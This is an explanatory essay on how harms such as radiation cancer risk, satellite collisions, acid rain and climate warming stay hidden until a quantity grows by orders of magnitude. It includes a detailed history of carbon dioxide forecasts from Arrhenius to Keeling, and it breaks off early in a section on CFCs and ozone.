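# Detecting harms that only appear after a quantity grows by several orders of magnitude

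## Why some harms cannot be seen while a quantity is small

Some activities do no noticeable harm on a small scale but serious harm once they have grown a hundredfold or a millionfold. Burning fossil fuels is the best-known example. Scientists measure such growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. These harms are hard to foresee because all the observations come from a range in which nothing seems wrong, and nobody has observed the range in which the harm might appear.

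Harm can be missing from the early record because it is too faint to measure, because something is still absorbing it, or because the harmful event is rare and has not happened yet. These cases develop very differently later, so it helps to write each one as a formula.

### Four ways that growth reveals harm

Call the growing quantity N. It might be tonnes of a gas, doses of a medicine or objects in orbit.

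In the simplest case, harm is proportional to the quantity: harm = aN, where N is the quantity and a is the harm that each unit does. The harm exists from the first unit, but it stays hidden until it passes the detection limit, the smallest change that measurement can tell apart from natural variation and instrument error. Cancer from ionizing radiation is an example. Brenner, Doll and colleagues (2003), in *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation*, supposed that a study of 500 people could measure the extra cancers from a dose of 1,000 millisieverts. (Natural background radiation delivers about 3 millisieverts a year.) If harm is proportional to dose, the study would then need 50,000 people at 100 millisieverts and about 5 million at 10 millisieverts. The extra cases grow with the dose times the number of people, while the random scatter in ordinary cancer cases grows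 with the square root of the number of people. When the dose falls tenfold, the study therefore has to be a hundred times larger to keep the ratio of the two the same.

Larger studies can detect smaller risks. *Updated Estimates of Radiation Risk for Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease* describes a later pooled analysis of more than 300,000 exposed workers, and its results support a risk that rises with dose even in the low range. Detection also depends on where one measures. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) used climate models to estimate when scientists with modern instruments, measuring from 1860, could first have detected human influence on the temperature of the atmosphere. They estimated about 1885 for the stratosphere, which cools as carbon dioxide builds up. According to the researchers' account in Scientific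 American, *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, warming from the same rise in carbon dioxide emerges in the lower atmosphere, where people live, only in the second half of the 20th century, more than sixty years later. They attribute this partly to the human and natural patterns resembling each other more closely there.

Square-law harm comes from pairs of objects meeting. N objects form N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 objects form 45 pairs and 1,000 objects form 499,500. For large N, the number of pairs is close to N²/2, so the harm is about aN², where a is a constant, and doubling the quantity makes the harm about four times as large. Collisions between satellites roughly follow this pattern. The formula assumes that the objects share one space and can all meet. If growth spreads them out so that each object meets only a few neighbours, the harm grows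 only in proportion to N.

In other cases, a sink removes or neutralises the growing quantity, as the ocean does when it takes up carbon dioxide. If the quantity is N and the sink can handle an amount C, then harm = max(0, N−C), which is zero up to C and equals the excess after that. Air pollution regulators use this formula unchanged. *Ecosystems impacts*, which documents a pollution model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, applies it to nitrogen that falls from the air onto land. The model subtracts a "critical load" from the amount deposited and enters zero if the result is negative. CLAD (2021), a committee of the US National Atmospheric Deposition Program, defines a critical load as an estimate of the exposure below which significant harm does not occur "according to present knowledge". C is therefore also an estimate, and ecologists may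 revise it downward after a regulator has relied on it.

A sink can fail by filling up or by being outpaced. If it fills up, N is the running total and C is the sink's capacity. If it is outpaced, N is the amount added each year and C is the amount removed each year. The excess then accumulates, so the harm can keep growing even after N stops growing.

The remaining possibility is that the harm is a rare event that becomes likely only over many trials. If each trial independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in N trials is 1−(1−p)^N. While N is far below 1/p, this chance is tiny and close to pN. At N = 1/p it is about 63%, and at a few times 1/p a failure is nearly certain. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* cites a 1989 paper by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller for the general point that, given enough trials, even a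 wildly improbable event will probably happen.

The expected number of failures is pN, so mathematically this is still proportional harm. It differs in that an observer sees a perfect record instead of a faint trend while N is small, and in how much damage a single failure does. The total number of failures is what matters when each one is mild, but if a single failure would be catastrophic, what matters is when the first one happens.

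Early clinical trials of the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine detected no major adverse effects, according to *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination*. After mass vaccination began, doctors in several countries recognised an unusual syndrome of blood clots with a low platelet count. *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19* gives a British rate of 14.9 cases per million first or unknown doses, with 24.8 million first doses given by September 2021. The rate is approximate because the cases come from voluntary reports. At that rate, the expected number of cases in a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would be 0.3, and the chance of no cases would be about three in four.

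The table compares the four kinds of harm when N grows a thousandfold. The starting harm is one unit in the first two rows, and the sink in the third can absorb ten times the starting quantity.

| Kind of harm | Formula | Before | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | aN | 1 | 1,000 |
| Square-law | aN² | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Sink exceeded | max(0, N−C) | 0 | 990 times the starting quantity |
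| Rare failure, p = one in a million | 1−(1−p)^N | 0.1% chance in 1,000 trials | 63% chance in 1,000,000 trials |

If one trial in a million fails on average, increasing the number of trials from a million to a billion raises the expected number of failures from 1 to 1,000. A tester who ran 1,000 trials at the outset would have had a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

### What a clean record rules out

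If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A failure rate p would produce no failures in n trials with probability (1−p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They give the rule for more than 30 trials. After 1,000 trials without a failure, its upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which would still mean 3 million failures over a billion trials. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes 3 billion trials without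 a failure, more than most products go through before release. The same arithmetic applies to testing a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a query.

The rule holds only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, therefore lists two things to check in any report of "zero events": how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long. A trial that follows patients for a month provides no evidence about harm that takes a year to develop, however many patients it includes. For a subgroup, n is the number of patients in that subgroup. If 50 of the 1,000 patients were over 80, the bound for people over 80 is 6%.

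The opposite mistake is to treat 3/n as the likely rate when it is only the highest rate consistent with the data. The true rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators, in their guidance, tell drug companies to use the rule when they assign a frequency to a side effect found only after a drug went on sale, and that this can make unobserved effects look more common than they are. In the vaccine example, a trial of 1,000 people with no cases would give an upper bound of 3,000 per million, about 200 times the rate that later emerged.

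*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a doctor is choosing between an old drug with a known 1% rate of some complication and a close chemical relative that has caused no complications in 100 patients. The upper bound on the new drug's rate is 3%, and a doctor who treated that as an estimate would reject a drug that is probably no worse. The paper recommends combining the clean record with other knowledge, such as how similar drugs behave, and using the whole range of uncertainty in the decision. That seems right where relevant knowledge exists. When the thing being tested is of a new kind, there may be little to combine with the record, and the plain bound at least requires no guesswork.

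### Thresholds and detection limits

A threshold is a level of the growing quantity beyond which harm rises much faster than before. It depends on the system that suffers the harm, whereas a detection limit depends on the instruments and the background noise. The record of harm stays flat below either one, whether the harm is proportional to the quantity but still too small to measure or a sink is still holding it at zero. In both cases the record eventually turns upward, and observers describe a sudden change.

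The two cases have very different practical consequences, though. When a detection limit hides a harm, people are already being harmed. A risk of one in 100,000 per person is too small for most studies to detect, yet in a population of 100 million it means 1,000 cases. Halving the quantity halves the cases, and no level is entirely safe. Below a true threshold, the harm is absent or slight, and keeping N under C avoids nearly all of it. A better instrument would reveal a harm hidden by a detection limit sooner, but it helps little with a true threshold unless it measures the sink's remaining capacity.

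More data from the low range often won't settle which situation one is in. Suppose a harm grows as N + 0.001N². At N = 1, the second term contributes a tenth of a percent of the total, and any analyst would report a straight line. At N = 1,000, the two terms are equal. At N = 1,000,000, the squared term is a thousand times the other, so the straight line underestimates the harm by a factor of about a thousand. Brenner and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in radiation risk. They drew five curves for the risk at very low doses, including a straight line, a line that bends upward and one with a threshold, and all five were compatible with what epidemiologists had measured at higher doses. They noted that being unable to measure a risk at doses too low to study implies nothing about whether the risk exists.

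Brenner and colleagues chose between the curves by considering mechanism. At 10 millisieverts of X-rays, most irradiated cell nuclei are hit by one electron track or at most a few, too far apart to damage DNA jointly. A dose ten times smaller damages a tenth as many cells, each in the same way, so the risk should fall in proportion. This is a good argument for extrapolating to lower doses. Extrapolating to higher doses is riskier, because the tracks crowd together and encounters that hardly ever happen at low density become more frequent. Brenner and colleagues accept that the straight line might fail at doses where damaged cells influence one another.

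None of this means that thresholds are common. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review of abrupt change in nature, notes that most studies use models because long, reliable records are rare. It cites a large meta-analysis of field data in which threshold-type responses were rarely detectable. Ecosystems vary and adapt, and their response may be gradual. For the climate, *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether anyone can yet predict large, irreversible shifts from observations. The forecasting studies it discusses assume one mathematical form of collapse, in which a stable state disappears as conditions change. It is also unclear whether the collapses in simulations are lasting or temporary. Noisy data could hide real thresholds, so the meta-analysis does not show that they are rare, but it does suggest that the shape of a curve is weak evidence of a threshold.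 A known sink with a measurable capacity is much better evidence.

### Harm that arrives late

A sink can be overloaded for a long time before any harm shows. A 2004 manual on acid rain, which Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, hosts for the United Nations convention on air pollution, describes how this happens in forest soil. Soil particles store calcium, magnesium and similar elements, and exchange them for the acid that arrives with the rain. While the store lasts, the water around the roots stays within safe limits, even though more acid is arriving than the soil can neutralise in the long run. Then the water's chemistry crosses its critical value, and some time later the trees begin to suffer. The manual calls the interval from the first excess to the first damage the "damage delay time". Soil buffers can delay a new chemical balance for years, decades or even centuries.

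Recovery is also delayed. Once the rain is clean enough again, the soil still has to rebuild its store and the forest has to regrow. According to the manual, recovery does not follow the same course as the damage in reverse. The delay between an action and its full effect is called a lag, and during it harm keeps growing after the action stops.

Lags are especially dangerous when a quantity grows rapidly. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and causes damage ten years later. When the first damage becomes visible, the quantity is already 32 times the level that caused it, and the damage will keep getting worse for ten more years even if growth stops immediately.

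### Which warnings people remember

Carbon dioxide, chlorofluorocarbons (the gases that damaged the ozone layer), antibiotics and satellites make good test cases because in each case someone wrote down an argument while the harm was still small or unmeasured, and we can check it against decades of later evidence. But they are a badly biased sample of warnings in general, since they became famous largely because the warnings turned out to be justified.

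The European Environment Agency encountered this bias when it compiled a history of ignored warnings. Every case in the first volume, published in 2001, involved a sound warning that nobody had acted on. The editors had asked industry for examples of unsound warnings that had led to action, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later searched the literature and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four met the paper's definition of a mistake, including the 1976 American mass vaccination against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

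Four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings fail. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had actually regulated and if later science gave high confidence that the risk did not exist. A scare that led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between coffee and cancer of the pancreas, fell outside the count however wrong it was. The more useful notion here is broader: a false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted on it. (A harm that people averted by acting does not make the warning false.)

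Allan Mazur of Syracuse University had a better sample for that purpose. He took 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971 from another researcher's list, published in 1977, before the outcome of many of them was clear. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Heavy press coverage did not affect how likely a warning was to be valid, but warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. The proportion does not apply directly to harms that appear only after growth by several orders of magnitude, because few of the warnings involved such growth and all were prominent enough to become controversies. Still, far more of them were wrong than the famous cases would lead one to expect. Failed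 forecasts of growth belong beside those cases, but finding them takes deliberate searching because few people write histories of disasters that did not happen.

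## Carbon dioxide: from Arrhenius in 1896 to Keeling's measurements

Carbon dioxide made up about three parts in ten thousand of the air in the 1890s and makes up a little over four today. It warms the Earth's surface by absorbing infrared radiation, the invisible heat that the ground gives off. The physicist John Tyndall identified this property in the laboratory in 1859, three years after a little-noticed experiment by the American Eunice Foote. For almost a century afterwards, most scientists who studied the gas were trying to explain the ice ages. The idea that burning coal might warm the planet was a by-product of that work, and most experts who considered it between 1900 and 1950 rejected it.

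### Högbom's comparison and Arrhenius's calculation

In the early 1890s the Swedish geologist Arvid Högbom drew up a budget of everything that adds carbon dioxide to the air or removes it, including industry. Arrhenius translated Högbom's results in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896). The world was mining about 500 million tons of coal a year, and burning it released about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide as the atmosphere already held. Högbom found that this was of the same order of magnitude as the amount removed by the weathering of rocks, the main process that takes the gas out of the air over geological time. He assumed that industry would match weathering only temporarily.

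Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist and physicist, wanted to know whether changes in carbon dioxide could have caused the ice ages. He divided most of the globe into bands of latitude and calculated how the temperature in each band and season would change if the air held 0.67, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 times as much carbon dioxide as it did then. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also absorbs heat, so he worked out the extra vapour and repeated the calculation. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the air by about 5°C near the equator and 6°C in the far north.

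Arrhenius also noticed that each time carbon dioxide increases by the same multiple, the temperature rises by roughly the same amount, so each doubling adds about as much warming as the one before.

Arrhenius warned that his warming figures for a doubling of carbon dioxide went beyond the measurements he had used and were probably too high. Climate models and the geological record now agree on about 3°C, give or take a degree, so he was too high by about a factor of two, which was accurate enough for a first warning about scale. Historians differ on how much credit he deserves. Weart (1997), in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, calls the calculations "almost worthless" because the data on absorption were so poor, and allows only that they showed the effect might be large enough to matter. Anderson, Hawkins and Jones (2016), in *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*,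 find his values for cloud, snow and humidity acceptable by modern standards and trace the excess to an instrument that could not measure the longer infrared wavelengths accurately.

Arrhenius was much further off on timing. In a lecture in 1896, he said that a doubling would take about 3,000 years at the current rate of burning. (A commentary by Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), *The Sky is Rising!*, gives his figure as 1,000 years, which matches Högbom's figure of a thousandth a year if all the gas stays in the air.) By 1908 coal burning had grown so much that he spoke of centuries, according to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics. He did not regard the warming as a harm, because Sweden is cold and he expected later generations to enjoy a milder climate.

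### Ångström's tube

In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published a laboratory result that seemed to refute Arrhenius. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation only in certain ranges of wavelength, called bands. Ångström's assistant, Herr Koch, passed infrared radiation through a tube containing somewhat less of the gas than a column of air contains from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. The gas absorbed about 10% of the radiation. When Koch cut the quantity by a third, the absorption fell only to about 9.6%. This suggested that a small amount of carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the radiation in its bands, a condition physicists call saturation, so adding more could make hardly any difference.

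Water vapour seemed to strengthen the case further, because it is far more abundant than carbon dioxide and its absorption bands appeared to cover the same wavelengths on the instruments of the time.

Ångström's argument was persuasive because he had a direct measurement, while Arrhenius had a year of arithmetic based on rough data. The overlap with water vapour seemed to be a separate reason for the same conclusion. Fleming's *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change* recounts that in 1929 the British meteorologist George Simpson described it as "now generally accepted" that changes in carbon dioxide had no appreciable effect on climate. The American Meteorological Society's standard reference work still included this view in 1951. Meanwhile, hardly anyone repeated the measurements. Weart points out that an author who needed infrared absorption data in 1938 had to use papers from 1905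 and 1911.

Koch's reading was slightly wrong, since a modern calculation puts the absorption with less gas at about 9%. The reasoning was the more serious problem, because a tube of gas at a single pressure and temperature does not behave like an atmosphere. The atmosphere is more like a stack of layers, each of which absorbs infrared radiation from its neighbours and radiates some of its own upward and downward. In the carbon dioxide bands, radiation from the ground is soon absorbed, as it was in the tube. The radiation that escapes to space in those bands comes from high up, where the gas overhead is too thin to stop it.

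Adding carbon dioxide raises the altitude from which heat escapes to space. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the Earth loses less heat than it receives from the Sun and warms until the two balance again. This happens even if the lower atmosphere is saturated. Ångström could not have measured the effect with his tube, because it had no thin, cold upper layer.

Water vapour doesn't prevent this either, because nearly all of it stays close to the ground while carbon dioxide spreads more evenly through the atmosphere, as the American physicist Gilbert Plass explained in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Scientific American, 1959). Better instruments also showed that at low pressure each broad absorption band splits into many narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the most important carbon dioxide lines do not coincide with those of water.

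Arrhenius had made much of this argument in a long reply in 1901, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4°C of warming, but his paper appeared in a journal that few meteorologists read. Scientists did not reopen the question until physicists had digital computers and detailed absorption data, much of it from military research. Plass used both in 1956 and got 3–4°C for a doubling. Other scientists did not trust his exact figure because he had left out changes in cloud and water vapour, but he had refuted the claim that more carbon dioxide could make no difference.

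### Callendar's warming

Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, was the first to argue that the warming had already begun. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (Callendar, 1938), he estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century and that three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this should warm the world by 0.003°C a year. Weather stations had recorded a rise of 0.005°C a year, so by his figures carbon dioxide explained more than half of it. He estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2°C.

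Callendar's critics made reasonable objections. The old measurements of carbon dioxide were unreliable because readings changed whenever the wind brought air from a factory or a forest, and one observer had found higher levels near a flock of sheep. Callendar had calculated how radiation carries heat but ignored convection, the rising of warm air, which carries a great deal of it. A warmer, moister atmosphere might also form more clouds and reflect more sunlight, an effect Callendar admitted nobody could yet calculate.

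Many meteorologists also thought that the recent warming was a natural fluctuation, and they were largely right. AIP attributes most of the warming up to 1940 to some natural cyclical effect, because emissions were still fairly low. According to Archer and Pierrehumbert, human influence first exceeded natural variability in the 1970s.

Callendar had nevertheless chosen his data well. Measurements of air trapped in old ice have since confirmed his figures for carbon dioxide, and his temperature record agrees closely with modern ones. He was right that the gas was increasing and that it warms the Earth, but most of the warming he offered as proof, which lasted until about 1940, came from natural variation. The northern hemisphere then cooled for some decades, and around 1970 the climate historian Hubert Lamb and others cited the cooling as a reason to doubt the whole theory. Neither the warming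 nor the cooling was a good test of the theory, because the effect of the gas was still smaller than the natural swings.

### How much the sea would take up

Even people who accepted the physics had a reason not to worry, because the sea holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air. Högbom estimated that the sea would absorb five-sixths of any added carbon dioxide. The American scientist Alfred Lotka put the share at 95% in 1924. The respected biologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson wrote in 1948 that the carbon cycle's "self-regulating mechanisms" could cope with the carbon from fossil fuels.

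The sea absorbs most of the carbon dioxide added to the air over many thousands of years. The effect on the coming century depended on how fast this happened, which nobody knew. In 1957 one reviewer found that published estimates of how long a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years.

Carbon-14 gave scientists a way to measure how much carbon from fossil fuels was in the air. It is a radioactive form of carbon that decays over thousands of years, so coal and oil no longer contain any. The chemist Hans Suess reported in 1955 that newer wood held a smaller proportion of carbon-14 than older wood, which meant that carbon from fossil fuels was reaching the air. The difference was barely 1%, and Suess concluded that the sea was taking up most of the emissions. More accurate studies a decade later found a much larger difference.

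Suess then joined Roger Revelle, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. In *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean*, Revelle and Suess (1957) calculated that a carbon dioxide molecule stays in the air for about ten years on average before entering the sea. They also estimated that the oceans turn over completely in several hundred years. Most of their paper treats this as fast enough to carry the extra gas into the deep ocean.

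But a molecule that enters the sea can be replaced by one that leaves it, and Revelle understood from the chemistry of seawater how much this mattered. Seawater is buffered, meaning that its dissolved substances react to resist changes in acidity. When it absorbs carbon dioxide, these reactions send much of the gas back into the air. Revelle worked out that the percentage increase in carbon dioxide in the air is about ten times the percentage increase in carbon in the surface water. If carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10%, the surface water needs only 1% more carbon to be in balance with it. The surface could therefore take up only about a tenth of what a simple calculation suggested.

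According to AIP's *Roger Revelle's Discovery*, Revelle taped the key paragraph onto a finished draft of the paper that mostly argued the opposite. Few readers grasped the paragraph's importance. Callendar read the paper and still wrote in 1958 that he could not understand why the sea was taking up so little carbon dioxide. The Swedish meteorologists Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson explained the point clearly in 1959, using a more realistic model of the ocean in which only the top 2% mixes quickly with the air.

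A rough calculation shows the combined effect of the two corrections. If the whole sea holds fifty times as much carbon as the air, its top 2% holds about as much as the air. This layer and the air would share any added carbon dioxide equally without buffering, but buffering leaves ten parts in the air for every one the layer absorbs. The deep sea can hold far more, but only as currents carry surface water down, which takes centuries.

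In practice the uptake is greater than that, because some water sinks every year and plants absorb carbon too. The US National Academy of Sciences report *Energy and Climate* (1977) found that the sea and living things had taken up about 44% of industrial carbon between 1959 and 1973. Carbon dioxide still built up in the atmosphere because emissions outpaced this very large sink long before it could fill up.

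### The cost of assuming constant emissions

Most of these scientists stated their forecasts "at the present rate" of burning, which amounts to predicting that industry will stop growing. Presenting a result this way is natural because it seems to avoid any prediction about industry.

By Högbom's figure, each year's coal adds 0.1% of the carbon dioxide originally in the air. If that rate stays constant and all of the gas stays in the air, a doubling takes 1,000 years. Suppose instead that the yearly addition grows by 4% a year, as fossil fuel use did in the 25 years before 1974, according to the National Academies. After t years, the total added, as a fraction of the original amount, is (e^(0.04t) − 1)/40, where 40 is the growth rate divided by the starting addition. The total reaches 1 when e^(0.04t) = 41, which takes about 93 years. If a sink removes half of everything emitted, people have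 to emit twice as much, so e^(0.04t) must reach 81, which takes about 110 years.

The table shows how many years a doubling would take for other combinations. The last column uses Högbom's own estimate of how much the sea would absorb.

| Growth of yearly emissions | No sink | Sink removes half | Sink removes five-sixths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 2% a year | 152 | 186 | 240 |
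| 4% a year | 93 | 110 | 137 |

If the sea absorbs half the carbon dioxide emitted, it delays the doubling of the gas in the atmosphere by 1,000 years under constant emissions, but by only 17 years if emissions grow 4% a year. The sea's uptake, which experts argued about, therefore mattered much less than the growth of industry, because under steady growth the waiting time depends only on the logarithm of the amount needed.

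Emissions growth of 2% a year, with half of the emitted carbon dioxide removed from the air, is closer to what happened than 4% growth for the whole century. Counting from 1896, the 2% rate gives a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide in the early 2080s, and AIP says a doubling is possible by the late 21st century. At 4%, it would have doubled by about 2006, even with half of the emissions removed. Arrhenius was wrong by a factor of two about the warming and by a factor of about 15 about the time a doubling would take.

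Callendar's forecast allows a more direct comparison. He expected a warming of 0.16°C by the end of the 20th century, and the actual figure was about 0.6°C. Anderson and colleagues fitted a formula to his results, ΔT = 2.28 ln(C/100) − 2.50, where ΔT is the change in temperature and C is the carbon dioxide in parts per million. They then entered the actual levels of greenhouse gases and of the airborne particles that cool the Earth. The formula gave a warming of 0.52°C. His physics, which left out almost all the feedbacks in modern models, accounts for less than 0.1°C of the error, and the rest comes from what he assumed would be in the air. (Part of that is methane and other gases that nobody was then considering, so his low estimate of carbon dioxide is not the only cause.)

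Revelle also assumed constant emissions, even after he had understood the chemistry. He calculated that carbon dioxide would level off after a few centuries, having risen by at most 40%. Before sending off the paper, he added that the increase might become significant within decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially. He had heard the chemist Harrison Brown predict that the world's population might reach 6 billion by 2050, which seemed radical in 1953, though the population passed 6 billion before 2000.

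Bolin and Eriksson assumed exponential growth and predicted that carbon dioxide would rise by about 25% by 2000, far faster than anyone had suggested in print. Yet in 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg still assumed a constant rate of increase. He wrote that carbon dioxide might at worst warm the world by 2°C over 400 years, which could "hardly be called cataclysmic". The world warmed by roughly another 1°C in the next 55 years.

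### How Keeling found the trend

By the mid-1950s several scientists wanted better measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. A Scandinavian group set up 15 stations but found only noise. Readings changed from day to day and differed between stations by as much as a factor of two. A leading meteorologist, Carl-Gustaf Rossby, thought it "almost hopeless" to get reliable estimates from such measurements in a limited area. Others expected a trend to take decades to find.

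The trend they were looking for was about one part per million a year, or 0.3%. If single readings scatter by 30%, it takes about 10,000 independent readings to reduce the uncertainty of their average to 0.3%. Averaging reduces only random error, and much of the Scandinavian scatter came from poor chemical analysis, which more stations would not have corrected.

Charles David Keeling, a young chemist whom Revelle had hired at Scripps, set out to remove the noise from measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He used an infrared gas analyser that was about ten times as accurate as earlier methods, and he calibrated it carefully. Many colleagues thought such precision was a waste of money because the concentration seemed to vary so much. Keeling suspected that it varied mainly near towns and vegetation, so he measured far from both, in Antarctica and high on the volcano Mauna Loa in Hawaii.

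Revelle had favoured large surveys of many places about a decade apart (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009, *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*). Such surveys would eventually have shown a trend. With continuous measurements, Keeling could also see a regular yearly cycle, which the Scripps CO2 Program calls the seasonal "breathing" of the planet in *The Early Keeling Curve*. Plants in the northern hemisphere take up carbon dioxide as they grow in summer and release it as they decay in winter. Once Keeling knew the cycle, he could separate it from the longer trend.

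Keeling (1960), in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, reported a small but persistent increase in carbon dioxide in Antarctica after only two full years of data. The rate was roughly that expected if the sea was not absorbing most of the emissions. He was slightly lucky, because an unusual natural release of carbon dioxide, linked to the Pacific warming known as El Niño, had exaggerated the rise in those years, as scientists found in the 1970s. But the Mauna Loa measurements continued, and each further year confirmed the trend.

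Keeling had shown that carbon dioxide was accumulating in the atmosphere. It took another forty years to establish that the gas was warming the Earth, because natural swings are much larger in the temperature record than in the carbon dioxide record, and measuring temperature somewhere else would not have avoided them.

### How the forecasts turned out

Before industrialization, the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. That rose to about 370 by 2000 and more than 420 by the mid-2020s, about 50% above the preindustrial level. AIP puts the warming at close to 1.5°C around 2024.

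| Forecast | Emissions assumed | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | Constant | CO2 doubles in about 3,000 years | Up by about half in 130 years |
| Callendar, 1938 | Roughly constant | 0.16°C of warming in the 20th century | About 0.6°C |
| Revelle and Suess, 1957 | Constant | CO2 levels off after centuries, up 40% at most | Up about 50% and still rising |
| Bolin and Eriksson, 1959 | Growing exponentially | CO2 up about 25% by 2000 | Close (see below) |

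The accuracy of Bolin and Eriksson's forecast depends on the starting point. Science News' *Science Past from the issue of May 9, 1959* reported the forecast as a 25% increase over the 150 years up to 2000. The real increase over that period was around 30%, so the forecast was slightly low. AIP says the increase reached 25% in 2010, which is true only if it is measured from the 1950s. By that measure, the forecast was about ten years early. Either error is small compared with those in the rows above. Bolin later predicted 370 to 395 parts per million for the end of the century, and the actual figure was at the bottom of that range.

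Temperature was harder to forecast. In 1959 Plass predicted that the world would warm by more than 3°F (1.7°C) by the end of the century, nearly three times as much as it actually warmed over the whole century. In 1972 the British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer forecast 0.6°C of warming by 2000, which AIP counts as correct. Because temperatures had dipped since the 1940s, much of the century's net warming came after his forecast. Sawyer saw "no immediate cause for alarm" but wanted more research.

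Several of these scientists also predicted when the warming would become obvious. Plass wrote in 1956 that the theory would be firmly established if carbon dioxide and temperature had both kept rising by the end of the century. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, quotes the passage. Revelle and others expected the signal to emerge at about the same time, and in 2001 the panel announced that scientists had detected global warming beyond doubt. These forecasts were valuable because they showed that the theory predicted an unremarkable temperature record in 1960 or 1970, so such a record was not evidence against it.

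The evidence so far suggests that the harm from carbon dioxide has mostly grown in proportion to emissions, but was at first too small to detect. In 2009 two papers showed that the warming at the moment emissions stop depends almost entirely on the total emitted up to then, regardless of when or where people emitted it. A trillion tonnes of carbon causes about 2°C of warming. Each of the first tonnes that Högbom counted therefore caused about as much warming as a later tonne. There may also be true thresholds, such as the loss of forests and wetlands that now absorb carbon, but predicting the warming of the 20th century did not depend on them.

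The total amount of carbon dioxide emitted matters because the gas leaves the air so slowly. In 2014 the IPCC stated that temperatures would stay roughly constant for many centuries after emissions stopped, whereas many people had assumed they would fall.

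## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 as refrigerants and later used them as propellants in spray cans. They suited both uses because they do not burn, are barely poisonous and react with almost nothing. They also last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, which lies roughly 10 to 50 km above the ground and contains most of the world's ozone. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer in people and harms many other living things.

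Two chemists predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, before anyone had measured a loss. They were right about the cause and about how long the damage would last. Over the next decade, experts repeatedly changed their estimates of how much ozone would eventually be lost, and they did not foresee that the loss would first become severe over Antarctica.

### Lovelock's measurements

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, using a very sensitive detector he had designed, found CFCs in air samples taken from Britain to Antarctica. He published the results in 1973 and wrote that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard", according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*. By 1974 a trillion molecules of air contained only about 100 molecules of CFC-12 and 60 of CFC-11, the two most common kinds. The gases are not poisonous at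 that level, and they did not seem to turn into anything else.

The measurements also showed that the air held roughly as much of these gases as industry had ever produced. Nothing was removing them at any noticeable rate, so they would keep accumulating. Lovelock took their stability as a reason not to worry, but it also meant that they would last long enough to reach a part of the atmosphere where they would break down.

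### Molina and Rowland's argument

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what happened to CFCs after their release. Mario Molina joined his research group in 1973 and worked on the question with him. They first looked for a process that would remove the gases from the lower atmosphere. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. The few measurements of the sea surface suggested that it was already in balance with the air, so there was no sign that the ocean was absorbing large amounts. Sunlight near the ground passes through the molecules without breaking them apart. The hydroxyl radical, a reactive fragment of water that breaks down most pollutants, cannot break down CFCs because the reaction would need too much energy.

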